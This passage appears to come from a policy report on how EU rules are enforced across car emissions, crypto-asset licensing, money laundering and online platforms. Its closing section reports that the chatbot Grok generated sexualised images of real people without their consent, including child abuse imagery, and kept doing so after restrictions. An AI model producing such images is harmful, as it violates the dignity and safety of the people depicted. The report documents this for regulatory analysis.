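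In its conclusions, published in March 2017, the inquiry committee blamed both the member states and the Commission. It found that no European authority had looked for defeat devices before September 2015, and that the member states had broken their legal duty to enforce the ban. The Commission had a duty to oversee the national authorities, though not to search for the devices itself, and the committee found that its failure to follow up its own scientists' warnings was maladministration. The Commission said in its defence that it had no clear evidence of illegal devices. The committee answered that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought", which is persuasive given the 2012 email. Before the scandal, the Commission had opened only one infringement procedure about motor vehicles, against Germany over air conditioning.

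National governments also weakened the new road test. The Commission had proposed a transitional road limit of 128 mg/km of NOx for diesel cars. On 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's notice, a committee of national representatives approved a limit of 168 mg/km, more than twice the laboratory limit. Gieseke and Gerbrandy name 11 countries that strongly opposed the stricter proposal, and report that some governments took a different position in public. The test still made a considerable difference. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the 168 mg/km limit. But the test does not cover very cold weather or aggressive driving, and manufacturers may tune their cars to perform well only in the conditions it covers, as they did with the old test.

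### Penalties and repairs after the scandal

In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. It also had to repair most of the affected cars or take them off the road. By contrast, the European Court of Auditors found in early 2019 that no EU member state had penalised any manufacturer for breaching the approval rules.

Some countries penalised Volkswagen under other laws. Volkswagen paid €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, and its subsidiary Audi paid €800 million to Bavaria. The Dutch consumer authority fined Volkswagen €450,000, the maximum for unfair commercial practices, and Italy's competition authority fined it €5 million. The German penalties were large, but none of the four came from an authority responsible for approving cars.

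Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million vehicles in the EU, over 8 million of them Volkswagens, mostly to update software. The few published tests suggest that the updates did little to reduce pollution. When Austrian, German and Swiss motoring clubs tested nine vehicles over a motorway cycle, NOx emissions were 25% lower on average after the update, but were still about 590 mg/km.

In December 2016 the Commission opened infringement procedures against seven countries. It accused Czechia, Greece and Lithuania of having no system of penalties for manufacturers. It accused Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom, which had issued approvals for the Volkswagen group's cars, of failing to penalise Volkswagen. None of these cases could change a car's approval or impose a penalty on Volkswagen.

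### Germany and Italy disagree about a Fiat

Germany also tested cars that other countries had approved. Its type-approval authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, concluded in 2016 that certain Fiat Chrysler vehicles had an illegal defeat device. German press reports described exhaust controls that switched off after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test lasted. Italy had approved the cars and did not accept the finding.

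EU law at the time gave Germany few ways to act on its results. It could ask Italy to check the cars, but only the authority that had granted an approval could effectively withdraw it. The European Commission's *Car emissions* confirms that the country that had approved a non-compliant model was responsible for correcting it. Germany could also refuse for up to six months to register new cars that seriously harmed the environment, but this would not have affected cars already on the road. If the two authorities still disagreed, the Commission could hold talks between them.

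In September 2016 Germany's transport ministry asked the Commission to mediate with Italy over the Fiat 500X, a small sport utility vehicle. By January 2017 Germany wanted Fiat Chrysler to recall three models. ANSA's *Berlin wants 500, Doblò, Jeep-Renegade FCA recalls* (2017) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that Italy had still not given convincing answers. The Commission examined Germany's test results and Italy's technical information. In March, EUobserver reported, it closed the mediation without deciding whether the 500X had an illegal device.

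Germany had no options left. It had tested the car, asked the home authority to act and taken the dispute to the Commission, but nobody had the power to settle it, whereas in data protection the board can settle such disputes.

The disagreement was at least partly about law rather than measurements. In March 2017 Italy's transport ministry published the results of its tests on 18 Euro 5 diesel vehicles. According to Autovista24's *FCA cleared as Italian diesel probe finds no defeat devices* (2017), the ministry said it had found no prohibited defeat devices, which left open whether the cars had devices that Italy considered lawful. The investigation's credibility also suffered because the ministry had at first let Fiat Chrysler skip some of the tests.

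On 17 May 2017 the Commission opened an infringement procedure against Italy. The Commission said that Fiat Chrysler had not sufficiently justified its device as technically necessary, and asked whether Italy had failed in its duty to correct the cars and penalise the company. Italy's transport minister replied that the documents his government had supplied showed a correct approval process (Euronews, *Italy in trouble over alleged Fiat Chrysler emission-test cheating*, 2017). Fiat Chrysler denied cheating.

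The Court of Justice clarified the law in December 2020, ruling in a French case that a manufacturer cannot justify a defeat device by the need to prevent gradual engine wear or clogging. Only a risk of sudden damage that makes driving dangerous can justify one. A year later, the Commission sent Italy a reasoned opinion, the last step before taking a country to the Court. By then, according to the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021), Italy had ordered a mandatory recall of the vehicles but had still not applied its penalties for illegal devices. Germany therefore got the recall it wanted from the Italian authority that had first refused to find a breach. The Commission's procedure over penalties had taken four and a half years to reach the reasoned opinion.

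Germany wanted Italy to act against Fiat Chrysler while the Commission was pursuing Germany itself for failing to penalise Volkswagen. Italy had fined Volkswagen under its consumer law but did not penalise Fiat Chrysler under its approval rules. This is what one would expect if regulators give more weight to jobs at home than to pollution abroad, but two countries are too few to establish a general pattern.

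### The new rules and the Commission's powers

The Commission had begun work on new approval rules in 2010 and published its proposal in January 2016. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), has applied since 1 September 2020. Manufacturers still need only one national approval, but other authorities and the Commission now have more power to check and correct it.

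Each member state has a market surveillance authority that must test cars already on the market. The EU AI Act uses the same type of body for AI systems. Governments must keep this testing strictly separate from granting approvals. Each country must run at least one test for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered in a year, with a minimum of five, and at least a fifth of the tests must measure exhaust emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, where buyers registered 455,158 light vehicles in 2016, would have to test 11 vehicles, only three of them for emissions. A minimum is still useful, because every country that had once run such tests voluntarily, except Sweden, had stopped.

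Separate rules require type-approval authorities to road-test some of the models they have approved. The auditors reported that France, Spain and Luxembourg would each have to check about five models a year, using three to ten vehicles per model. Environmental and safety groups can also apply to be recognised as independent testers, but portable testing equipment costs about €80,000, so few are likely to test many cars.

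More importantly, the Commission can now test cars itself and act on the results. It can suspend or withdraw an approval, order a recall across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, or €3 billion for a model with 100,000 cars sold. According to a European Parliament summary, a member state that restricts a vehicle or orders its correction must inform the Commission and the other countries, and owners do not pay for the repairs. If two authorities disagreed about a car today, the Commission could settle the matter itself instead of spending years on a case against a government.

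The Commission can fine a manufacturer only if national authorities have not already done so. This rule prevents double punishment, but a government could use it to protect a local company by imposing a small fine first. The regulation requires penalties to be effective and dissuasive but gives no detailed guidance on their size. The auditors noted that type-approval authorities had no history of fining manufacturers from which to judge what they would do.

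Before using this power, the Commission also had to adopt a further regulation on how to impose, calculate and collect fines. Eurlexa, a website that lists EU legislation, gives the date of that regulation as 5 May 2022, so for the first 20 months after the new rules took effect, the Commission had the power to fine manufacturers but no procedure for doing so. Testing needed less legal preparation. The Joint Research Centre expanded its laboratories and planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than the EPA's average of 40 between 2009 and 2013.

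The Commission also reviews how national authorities grant approvals and supervise technical services. Officials from two other countries may examine an authority's supervision of its technical services. These checks address some of the conflicts the inquiry described, but the manufacturer still chooses where to apply and pays for the tests. German environmental groups proposed a more radical change, in which manufacturers would certify their own cars and an independent body, ideally an environment agency, would test them on the road.

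This proposal resembles the American system in some respects. US manufacturers run their own approval tests, and the EPA repeats about 15% of them, choosing some at random and others by risk. Manufacturers pay fees there too, but the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides the agency's budget. The American example suggests that manufacturers can safely run the first tests if an independent authority repeats enough of them and can refuse the next approval. In the EU, a small country may have to run only one emissions test a year on cars already on the market, so the Joint Research Centre will have to do much of the independent testing.

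## Crypto-asset firms: national licences under European peer review

Like a carmaker, a company that sells crypto-asset services in the EU needs approval from only one national regulator. Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people hold and trade on shared electronic ledgers. These firms need few buildings or local staff, so they can choose their home country largely for its regulator. This time, ESMA could review the national regulators from the start, and it opened its first review in the fourth month of the new licensing system.

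### How the licence works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as MiCA (Markets in Crypto-Assets), has applied since 30 December 2024 to firms that run trading platforms, hold customers' tokens, exchange tokens for money or give advice about them. A firm applies for a licence in the member state where it has its registered office. It must do at least part of its business there and have its real management and at least one director in the EU. The minimum capital is €50,000 to €150,000, depending on the services, or more if the firm's fixed costs are high. A large platform could meet these conditions in almost any member state.

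The regulator has 25 working days to check that the application is complete and another 40 to decide. It can pause the process for up to 20 working days while it waits for more information. A well-prepared firm can therefore get its licence within a few months.

The licence is valid throughout the EU. To enter another country, the firm tells its own regulator which services it will offer there. The regulator has ten working days to inform the host country's authority, and the firm has to wait at most 15 calendar days after giving notice before it can start. The host authority cannot reassess the firm or require it to open a local office. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* describes national regulators as gatekeepers for the whole single market, because the licensing decision is their main opportunity to check a firm on behalf of customers across the EU.

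Host authorities have some power to protect their own residents under the provision reproduced in ESMA's *Article 102 precautionary measures*. A host authority with "clear and demonstrable grounds" for suspecting irregularities must first notify the home authority and ESMA. It can act itself only if the irregularities continue despite the home authority's measures and amount to a breach of MiCA. Its measures can include barring the firm from its territory. A home authority that objects can ask ESMA for a binding settlement, much as data protection authorities can turn to their board.

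Article 102 gives host authorities more power than Germany had over the Fiats already on its roads. But it is written for cases where the home authority has already taken some measures, and it sets no deadline for taking them, so it is unclear whether a host authority can act when the home authority does nothing. The article also covers only the firm's conduct, so a host authority that thinks another country issued a licence too quickly has to wait until the firm does something wrong.

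### Transitional periods of different lengths

Many crypto firms were already operating when MiCA took effect, often under national registration schemes that dealt mainly with money laundering. MiCA let them continue without a new licence until 1 July 2026, or until a regulator decided on their application if that came sooner. A member state could shorten or remove this period if it considered its old rules less strict than MiCA. ESMA's *List of grandfathering periods decided by Member States* (2024), as later updated, shows how much the choices varied.

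| Length | End | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | June 2025 | Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia |
| 9 months | September 2025 | Sweden |
| 12 months | December 2025 | Austria, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| 18 months | 1 July 2026 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Romania, Spain |

Belgium and Portugal had not announced a transitional period. Some of the countries with an 18-month period set much earlier deadlines for applying. In Denmark, a firm had to apply by 30 December 2024 to benefit. Spain originally chose 12 months and switched to 18 in December 2025, weeks before its period was due to end. Lakeman, Arizón and Pizeta (2025) point out in *MiCA cliff edge risk in Spain mitigated* that Spain had issued few licences by then.

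The differences mattered because a firm relying on a transitional period had no passport. ESMA's *Statement on MiCA Transitional Measures* (2024) gives the example of a firm that applies for its licence in a country with a 12-month period and also has customers in a country with a 6-month period. If the licence arrives only at the end of the 12 months, the firm has no right to serve its customers in the second country during the last six months.

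A firm with Dutch and Polish customers needed a passport by the end of June 2025, so a regulator that could issue one in time was more attractive than one that wanted to examine its application more closely. MiCA also allowed a simplified procedure for firms that already held a national licence, which helped countries with an existing licensing law.

ESMA's *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026), published in April, said that firms without a licence must have wound down their EU business by 1 July. By June it was clear that some significant firms would miss the deadline. According to Charltons Quantum's *European Union* (2026), ESMA told these firms to stop taking new customers immediately, to hold existing customers' tokens only as long as an orderly exit required, and to announce a date for automatically closing any remaining positions. Enforcement fell to national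 regulators, which "may, where necessary, take coordinated action" (ESMA, 2026).

### The review of Malta

Malta was well placed to compete for early applicants. It had passed a crypto licensing law in 2018 and used it to shrink the industry. More than 180 companies registered at first, but only 13 obtained a licence, Christopher Buttigieg, head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt. The MFSA had grown from 230 staff in 2018 to 550, and it began accepting MiCA applications several months before other regulators. The trading platform Gemini gave the early start as a reason for choosing Malta after first considering Ireland, according to AFP's *EU crypto regulation hampered by national flaws*. A larger platform, OKX, had planned to make France its European base and hire about 100 people there, but it also went to Malta.

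Malta licensed two large platforms, OKX and Crypto.com, within weeks of MiCA taking effect. Reuters' *Crypto giants set for EU green light amid growing regulatory rift* reported in June 2025 that other regulators had complained about the speed in closed meetings, and that one senior official had questioned whether countries with so few supervisory staff could do the job properly. France's market regulator, the AMF, warned publicly of a "regulatory race to the bottom". Malta's regulator, the MFSA, had issued four licences by then and attributed its speed to experience. A person familiar with the thinking in Luxembourg, which was about to license the American platform Coinbase, told Reuters that the critics had their own interests at stake because their countries were losing business.

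In April 2025 ESMA's Board of Supervisors ordered a fast-track peer review of the MFSA. The review committee, which also included staff from the European Banking Authority (EBA), examined how the MFSA had licensed a single firm, which ESMA did not name, and supervised it in its first months. ESMA published the results on 10 July. The committee found that the MFSA fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on licensing.

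The committee gave the MFSA its top rating for resources, finding that it had enough supervisors and that they knew the industry well. This undercut the complaint that Malta was too small for the job. But the MFSA had granted the licence while material problems with the firm's business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering were unresolved. CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* quotes the committee as saying the process "should have been more thorough" and reports its view that it should have taken longer. The committee judged the MFSA's response to certain events after the licence largely appropriate.

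A regulator can reasonably license a firm that still has minor points to settle, but weak controls against money laundering are harder to excuse when the firm can take customers in 27 countries within weeks. The MFSA had enough staff and knowledge, so the findings are consistent with the suspicion that it hurried to win business. They do not prove it, because the committee reviewed only one licence in one country. Judging whether Malta was less careful than the other regulators that issued licences early would require similar reviews of them.

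The committee does not seem to have thought the weaknesses were unique to Malta, because it addressed much of its advice to all national regulators. It asked them to judge a firm by the size it expects to reach, examine how far it depends on other companies in its group, and make sure it can block malicious transactions after a hack. It also asked them to check whether a firm promotes unregulated products in a way that could lead customers to think those products are regulated.

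The MFSA presented the report as good news. Its announcement said the report confirmed that the authority was "largely meeting expectations" overall and supported Malta's position as a leading jurisdiction (MFSA, 2025). The MFSA's chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, trusted that the report would give further confidence to firms considering a Maltese licence. The announcement did not mention the lower rating for licensing. "Largely" is a fair average of the three ratings, but other countries rely most on the licensing decision, where the MFSA did worst. Buttigieg was more open about this when he spoke to BusinessNow.mt, and said the MFSA had given itself until the end of September to carry out all the recommendations.

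### The limits of a peer review

The review had no effect on the firm's licence. ESMA can criticise how a national regulator reached its decision, but under MiCA only the home authority can withdraw the licence. ESMA or a host authority can ask the home authority to check whether a firm still meets the conditions, but the home authority decides whether it does. The MFSA could comply with every recommendation by improving its procedure for future applicants. Customers in other countries depended on the MFSA to also make the licensed firm fix the problems it should have fixed before getting its licence.

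In September 2025 the AMF's president, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, responded by telling Reuters (2025) that France might try to block firms licensed elsewhere in the EU, as part of a push to move supervision to ESMA. Article 102 would have made this difficult unless the AMF could show that a particular firm was breaking the rules. On 15 September the AMF and its Austrian and Italian counterparts published a joint paper on how to strengthen MiCA. Their proposals included independent cybersecurity audits before a firm gets its licence and regularly afterwards, according to the law firm Ashurst.

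ESMA could in principle have gone beyond a peer review and investigated the MFSA for a breach of EU law. It would have needed evidence that the MFSA had broken the law and not only fallen short of expectations. The heads of the national regulators would then have had to vote for a finding against a fellow regulator. The EBA, which has the same kind of board, had already asked its members to vote on such a finding in a much bigger case.

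### The vote on Danske Bank

In September 2018 Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, disclosed that foreign customers had moved about €200 billion through its Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, roughly ten times Estonia's annual economic output. The bank believed a large part of the payments was suspicious. Russia's central bank had warned the Danish regulator about the branch in 2007. Estonia's regulator was responsible for money-laundering checks at the branch and Denmark's for the bank as a whole, and each blamed the other.

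The Commission asked the EBA to find out whether the two regulators had broken EU law. The EBA opened a formal investigation in February 2019, and a panel concluded in a draft recommendation that both had broken EU law. On 16 April the EBA's Board of Supervisors rejected the draft, and the EBA closed the case.

To pass, the draft needed a simple majority of the board's voting members, who were the heads of the banking regulators in the EU's then 28 member states. It also needed separate majorities among the 19 countries in the EU's banking union, where the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks, and among the nine countries outside it, including Denmark. The EU had introduced this double majority so that the banking union could not outvote the other countries. As a result, five regulators from outside the union could block a finding that the other 23 supported.

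The board had a respectable legal argument for rejecting the draft. EU money-laundering law then consisted mostly of directives, which leave much of the detail to national law, so poor supervision did not automatically breach EU law. But the members also had their own reasons to vote no. Finding a breach would have set a standard that others could later apply to the members' own mistakes, and it might have encouraged lawsuits against the two regulators. The members would also need Danish and Estonian help in future cases. The European Court of Auditors later found written evidence of attempts to lobby the panel's members during its deliberations.

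As with Volkswagen, the heaviest penalty came from the United States. Danske Bank pleaded guilty to fraud there in December 2022 and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

The data protection board also consists of national regulators, yet it overruled Ireland several times. One likely reason is that its members were deciding how to treat a company with users in their own countries, and they could demand a larger fine without declaring that the Irish regulator had broken the law. In the Danske case, the vote was only on whether two fellow regulators had broken the law. ESMA's board agreed to examine Malta, but a peer review was much easier to support because it has no legal consequences for the regulator.

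### A central authority for money laundering

After Danske and several similar scandals, the EU decided to supervise some firms centrally. Its Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), based in Frankfurt, began work in July 2025. In 2027 it will choose a first group of about 40 banks and other financial firms that operate in at least six member states and present a high risk of money laundering, and it will supervise them directly from 2028. A crypto firm with a passport can reach six countries without opening a branch, and Charltons Quantum notes that AMLA will supervise some high-risk crypto firms.

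A full-time executive board, made up of a chair and five independent members, will make decisions about these firms, so national supervisors will not have to vote against one another. AMLA can also ask the Commission for permission to take over supervision of another financial firm temporarily if the national supervisor does not deal with a serious problem. ESMA has a similar procedure for taking over a case, but it can only issue an order to the firm, not become its supervisor.

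AMLA's powers cover only money laundering. National regulators will still license crypto firms and supervise their finances, computer systems and treatment of customers. AMLA could have dealt directly with one of the five kinds of problem that the MFSA left unresolved.

### The proposal to move crypto firms to ESMA

Under the Commission's December 2025 proposal, summarised in the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the further development of capital market integration* (2025), ESMA would supervise every crypto firm in the EU, but only the significant trading venues. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) explains that crypto services are cross-border by nature and that, because the industry is new, the EU could build up expertise in one place from the start.

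The proposal would also change who takes decisions inside ESMA. A new Executive Board of five independent members would decide on individual firms, run peer reviews and settle disputes between regulators. In some cross-border cases where a home authority had failed to act, the board could give instructions to that authority or directly to the firm. The heads of the national regulators could object to its main decisions only by a reinforced qualified majority. Opponents of a decision would therefore have to find the votes, whereas in the Danske case a finding failed because it could not win a majority.

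In its opinion of 9 April 2026, quoted in CoinGeek's *ECB backs centralized oversight of major crypto firms*, the ECB supported the Commission's plan to transfer licensing, monitoring and enforcement for all crypto firms. It expected the transfer to reduce fragmentation and cross-border risks. Banks that offer crypto services would stay under their banking supervisors. Malta opposed the plan and, according to CoinGeek, suggested that other countries were jealous of its success in attracting large platforms.

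Most governments accepted a role for ESMA but thought it disproportionate for ESMA to supervise every crypto firm, since some are small and serve only local customers. The Council of the EU recorded that a broad majority at a meeting of finance ministers on 5 May 2026 wanted ESMA to supervise only significant firms.

The Czech and Italian Chambers of Deputies submitted formal opinions that the proposal breached subsidiarity, the rule that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The Commission must reconsider a proposal if such opinions represent at least 18 of the 54 votes held by national parliaments. These two chambers have one vote each, so their objections had political weight but no legal effect.

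Markus Ferber, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the draft regulation, published his version on 11 June. According to *Examining the June 2026 Rapporteur reports on MISP* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026), it would replace ESMA's supervision of all crypto firms with a tiered system based on their significance. It went further than the Commission in other parts of the market, giving ESMA supervision of every clearing house and all 32 securities depositories, but it raised the threshold for opening an investigation into a breach of EU law. ESMA would therefore supervise more firms itself, but would find it harder to step in when a national regulator neglected one of the others. Members of Parliament then tabled more than 1,900 amendments to the package, which, according to PwC Legal's *MISP moves into political negotiation*, pulled in both directions.

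Finance ministers settled the main points of their position on 9 October 2026. Only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA supervision immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*. Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026) lists a dozen countries that had pressed for safeguards for national regulators, including Malta, Luxembourg, Italy and Austria. The Italian and Austrian market regulators, however, had joined the French push for stronger European rules a year earlier. Belgium abstained. Financial services commissioner Maria Luís Albuquerque said the Commission "deeply regrets" the compromise, and ECB president Christine Lagarde shared the concerns about its scope and governance.

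Lagarde's concern about governance was justified. In the ministers' version, the Executive Board would decide on the firms that ESMA supervises directly, but it could only make recommendations about decisions addressed to national regulators, including those on disputes and breaches of EU law. The heads of the national regulators would still make these decisions. If a crypto firm stayed under national supervision, a finding against its regulator would therefore need their approval, as in the Danske case.

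Much therefore depends on which firms count as significant. Governments disagreed over whether to use only numerical criteria, such as size and market share, or also to consider membership of a larger financial group, according to Agence Europe's *Nicosia seeks clarity over which entities will be supervised*. A threshold based on size would cover the large platforms that caused the argument over Malta. It would miss a medium-sized firm with nearly all its customers abroad, even though its home authority has the least reason to act. A test based on the share of customers outside the home country would catch that firm and leave purely local firms with their national regulators, which is what most governments said they wanted.

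National regulators still license and supervise all crypto firms in December 2026. The Council of the EU had aimed for an agreement with Parliament by the end of the year, but negotiations cannot begin until Parliament settles its own position. It had not done so by the end of October, so the end-of-year target looks out of reach. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Competitiveness mandate for Esma faces uphill battle*, described Parliament as the last chance for those who want to change ESMA's approach. Bentzien reported in *EU-Finanzminister unterstützen erweiterte Rolle für Esma* that, even after an agreement, EU finance ministers want to introduce the new structure over two years.

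## Online platforms: the largest firms supervised from Brussels

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on how online services deal with illegal and harmful content, the European Commission directly supervises the largest services, including social networks and online marketplaces, and national regulators supervise the rest. The Commission can act without waiting for a national regulator to fail. Governments are still debating whether to make the same change for crypto firms.

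### How the law divides the work

The stricter rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services publish their own user numbers, and the Commission designates those that reach the threshold as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* put the number of designated services at 28 at the end of August 2026. The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* shows that 17 of these have their main EU establishment in Ireland.

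A designated service must assess the systemic risks it creates every year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and act to reduce them. It must also keep a public archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains.

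Other duties, such as avoiding deceptive design and handling users' complaints, apply to platforms of every size. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-841/25* (2026), the country where a platform has its main establishment enforces these duties, even against the largest platforms, unless the Commission has opened proceedings for the same infringement. The social network X therefore has two supervisors. The Commission oversees its systemic risks, while Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened a case in November 2025 about how X handles complaints.

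Each country names one authority as its Digital Services Coordinator. If a host coordinator suspects that a service based elsewhere is breaking the rules, it can ask the home coordinator to investigate and should receive an answer within two months. If the host coordinator gets no answer or disagrees with the one it gets, a board of the national coordinators can refer the matter to the Commission. The Commission can ask the home coordinator to review the matter, but the home coordinator still makes the decision. The DSA's backstop for smaller platforms is therefore weaker than the data protection board, which can bind a national authority.

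Any coordinator can send the Commission a reasoned request to examine a suspected breach by one of the largest platforms, and the Commission decides what to do with it. When Poland asked for a €250 million fine against Meta, the Commission confirmed that it had received the evidence and would consider it in its existing investigation. REVERA's *Poland Seeks a €250 Million Fine Against Meta from the European Commission* notes that Poland could not impose the fine itself and that the Commission had no deadline for replying.

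The largest services also pay for their own supervision through an annual fee. Each provider's share depends mainly on its number of users and cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. The fee gives the Commission little reason to be lenient, because a platform cannot take its fees to another supervisor the way a carmaker can switch approval authorities. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The Court left the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

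### Countries without a working coordinator

Governments had until 17 February 2024 to appoint a coordinator, give it powers and set penalties. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to do so (Kroet, 2025, *European Commission sues five countries for not applying digital platform rules*). Poland had not formally appointed a coordinator, while the other four had named one but not given it the necessary powers.

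The referrals have achieved little so far. When the Commission announced them, it had not yet filed the lawsuits, and a Czech ministry spokesperson quoted in European Newsroom's *Brussels sues five EU countries including the Czech Republic* pointed out that the country faced no fines for now. The Commission filed its action against Spain on 17 December 2025, 22 months after the deadline, although Spain did not dispute that it had failed to act. The action seeks only a declaration that Spain broke the law and payment of legal costs. The Commission could not yet ask for a fine, because a first action can seek one only if the case concerns a directive, and the DSA is a regulation. The Court does not appear to have ruled yet.

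In Poland, parliament passed the missing law, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it on 9 January 2026, arguing that it would lead to censorship. Pulse Z's *Legal Gaps in Oversight* reports that the head of Poland's telecoms regulator has filled the role temporarily, without a permanent legal mandate. Polskie Radio (2026) reported that the other four countries had not completed the required steps either.

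These delays affect smaller services based in the five countries and users there, whose complaints should go through their own coordinator, but the Commission can still supervise the largest platforms. The gap can also affect a large platform that loses users. Stripchat, an adult video site established in Cyprus, fell below the user threshold, so on 27 May 2025 the Commission ended its designation, with effect four months later. The decision left Cyprus responsible for Stripchat's continuing obligations, although less than three weeks earlier the Commission had decided to sue Cyprus for not empowering its coordinator. The Commission continued its own case against the site and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

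### The first three fines

By early November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA. The dates and amounts below come from its list of enforcement actions.

| Company | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 23½ months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
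| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |

The Commission found three breaches in its decision against X, as summarised in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). X's paid blue checkmark misled users about whether an account was genuine, its archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the full text of the decision in January 2026, before the Commission had published it. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a checkmark. The Commission addressed the decision to Musk personally and to three companies, because he controls them.

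The AliExpress case dealt more directly with systemic risk. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* reports that the marketplace had not checked whether it had enough moderators for their workload, and that its recommendation system promoted illegal products. Some illegal listings stayed online for weeks after being reported. The Commission reduced the fine partly because the law was new.

These cases moved somewhat faster than the WhatsApp case under data protection law, which took 32 months. No home authority had to write a draft and defend it against eight others. But the Commission still had to gather evidence and let the company respond, and some cases have taken longer. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and was still issuing preliminary findings in December 2026, this time over scam advertisements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing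 to curb scam ads under digital rules*.

A fine does not end a case either. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches. The Commission accepted its plan for advertising and research data in July 2026. The parts of the 2023 case about illegal content and X's recommendation system, arguably the most important, are still open after nearly three years.

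### Grok: one AI system under several laws

On 29 December 2025 xAI, which belongs to the same group as X, launched an image-editing feature for its chatbot Grok. X users could have Grok remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person, and the result could appear publicly on X. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X restricted the feature on 8 January, though paying subscribers kept some of it.

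Four authorities in Europe opened or widened cases within seven weeks of the launch, and a Dutch charity went to court.

| Who | Legal basis | Opened | Powers | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutor | French criminal law | 2 January 2026, as part of a 2025 case | Searches, summonses, criminal charges | Searched X's office in February; investigating judges took over in May |
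| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | 12 January 2026 | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; can ask a court to block the site | Narrowed in October; no provisional decision reported |
| European Commission | DSA, systemic-risk duties | 26 January 2026 | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover; inspections; interim measures | No preliminary findings reported |
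| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | 16 February 2026 | Fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover; orders to change or stop the use of data | No decision reported |
| Amsterdam District Court | Dutch civil law, urgent procedure | Early 2026, on the charity's claim | Injunction backed by daily penalties | Ordered X and xAI to stop on 26 March |

The authorities are asking different questions about the same images. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* adds that the Commission is checking whether X sent it a special risk report beforehand, as the law requires when a new function substantially changes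 a platform's risks.

X may struggle to defend itself on this point. Vergnolle read the company's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". X could argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that every version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. If the Commission lets platforms leave such systems out of their reports, companies can avoid much of the DSA by placing a risky product in a sister company.

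Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X had the right to use people's personal data in this way. As X's lead authority, it is handling the case for the whole EU.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, can act against X but not against everything Grok does. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, depending for instance on whether users can share content with one another. Ofcom could not investigate the production of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. Until Parliament changes the law, no online safety regulator has authority over images that users make privately in the Grok app. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation.

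Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X until the company fixed this. On 14 October 2026 Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. That week, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cited Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

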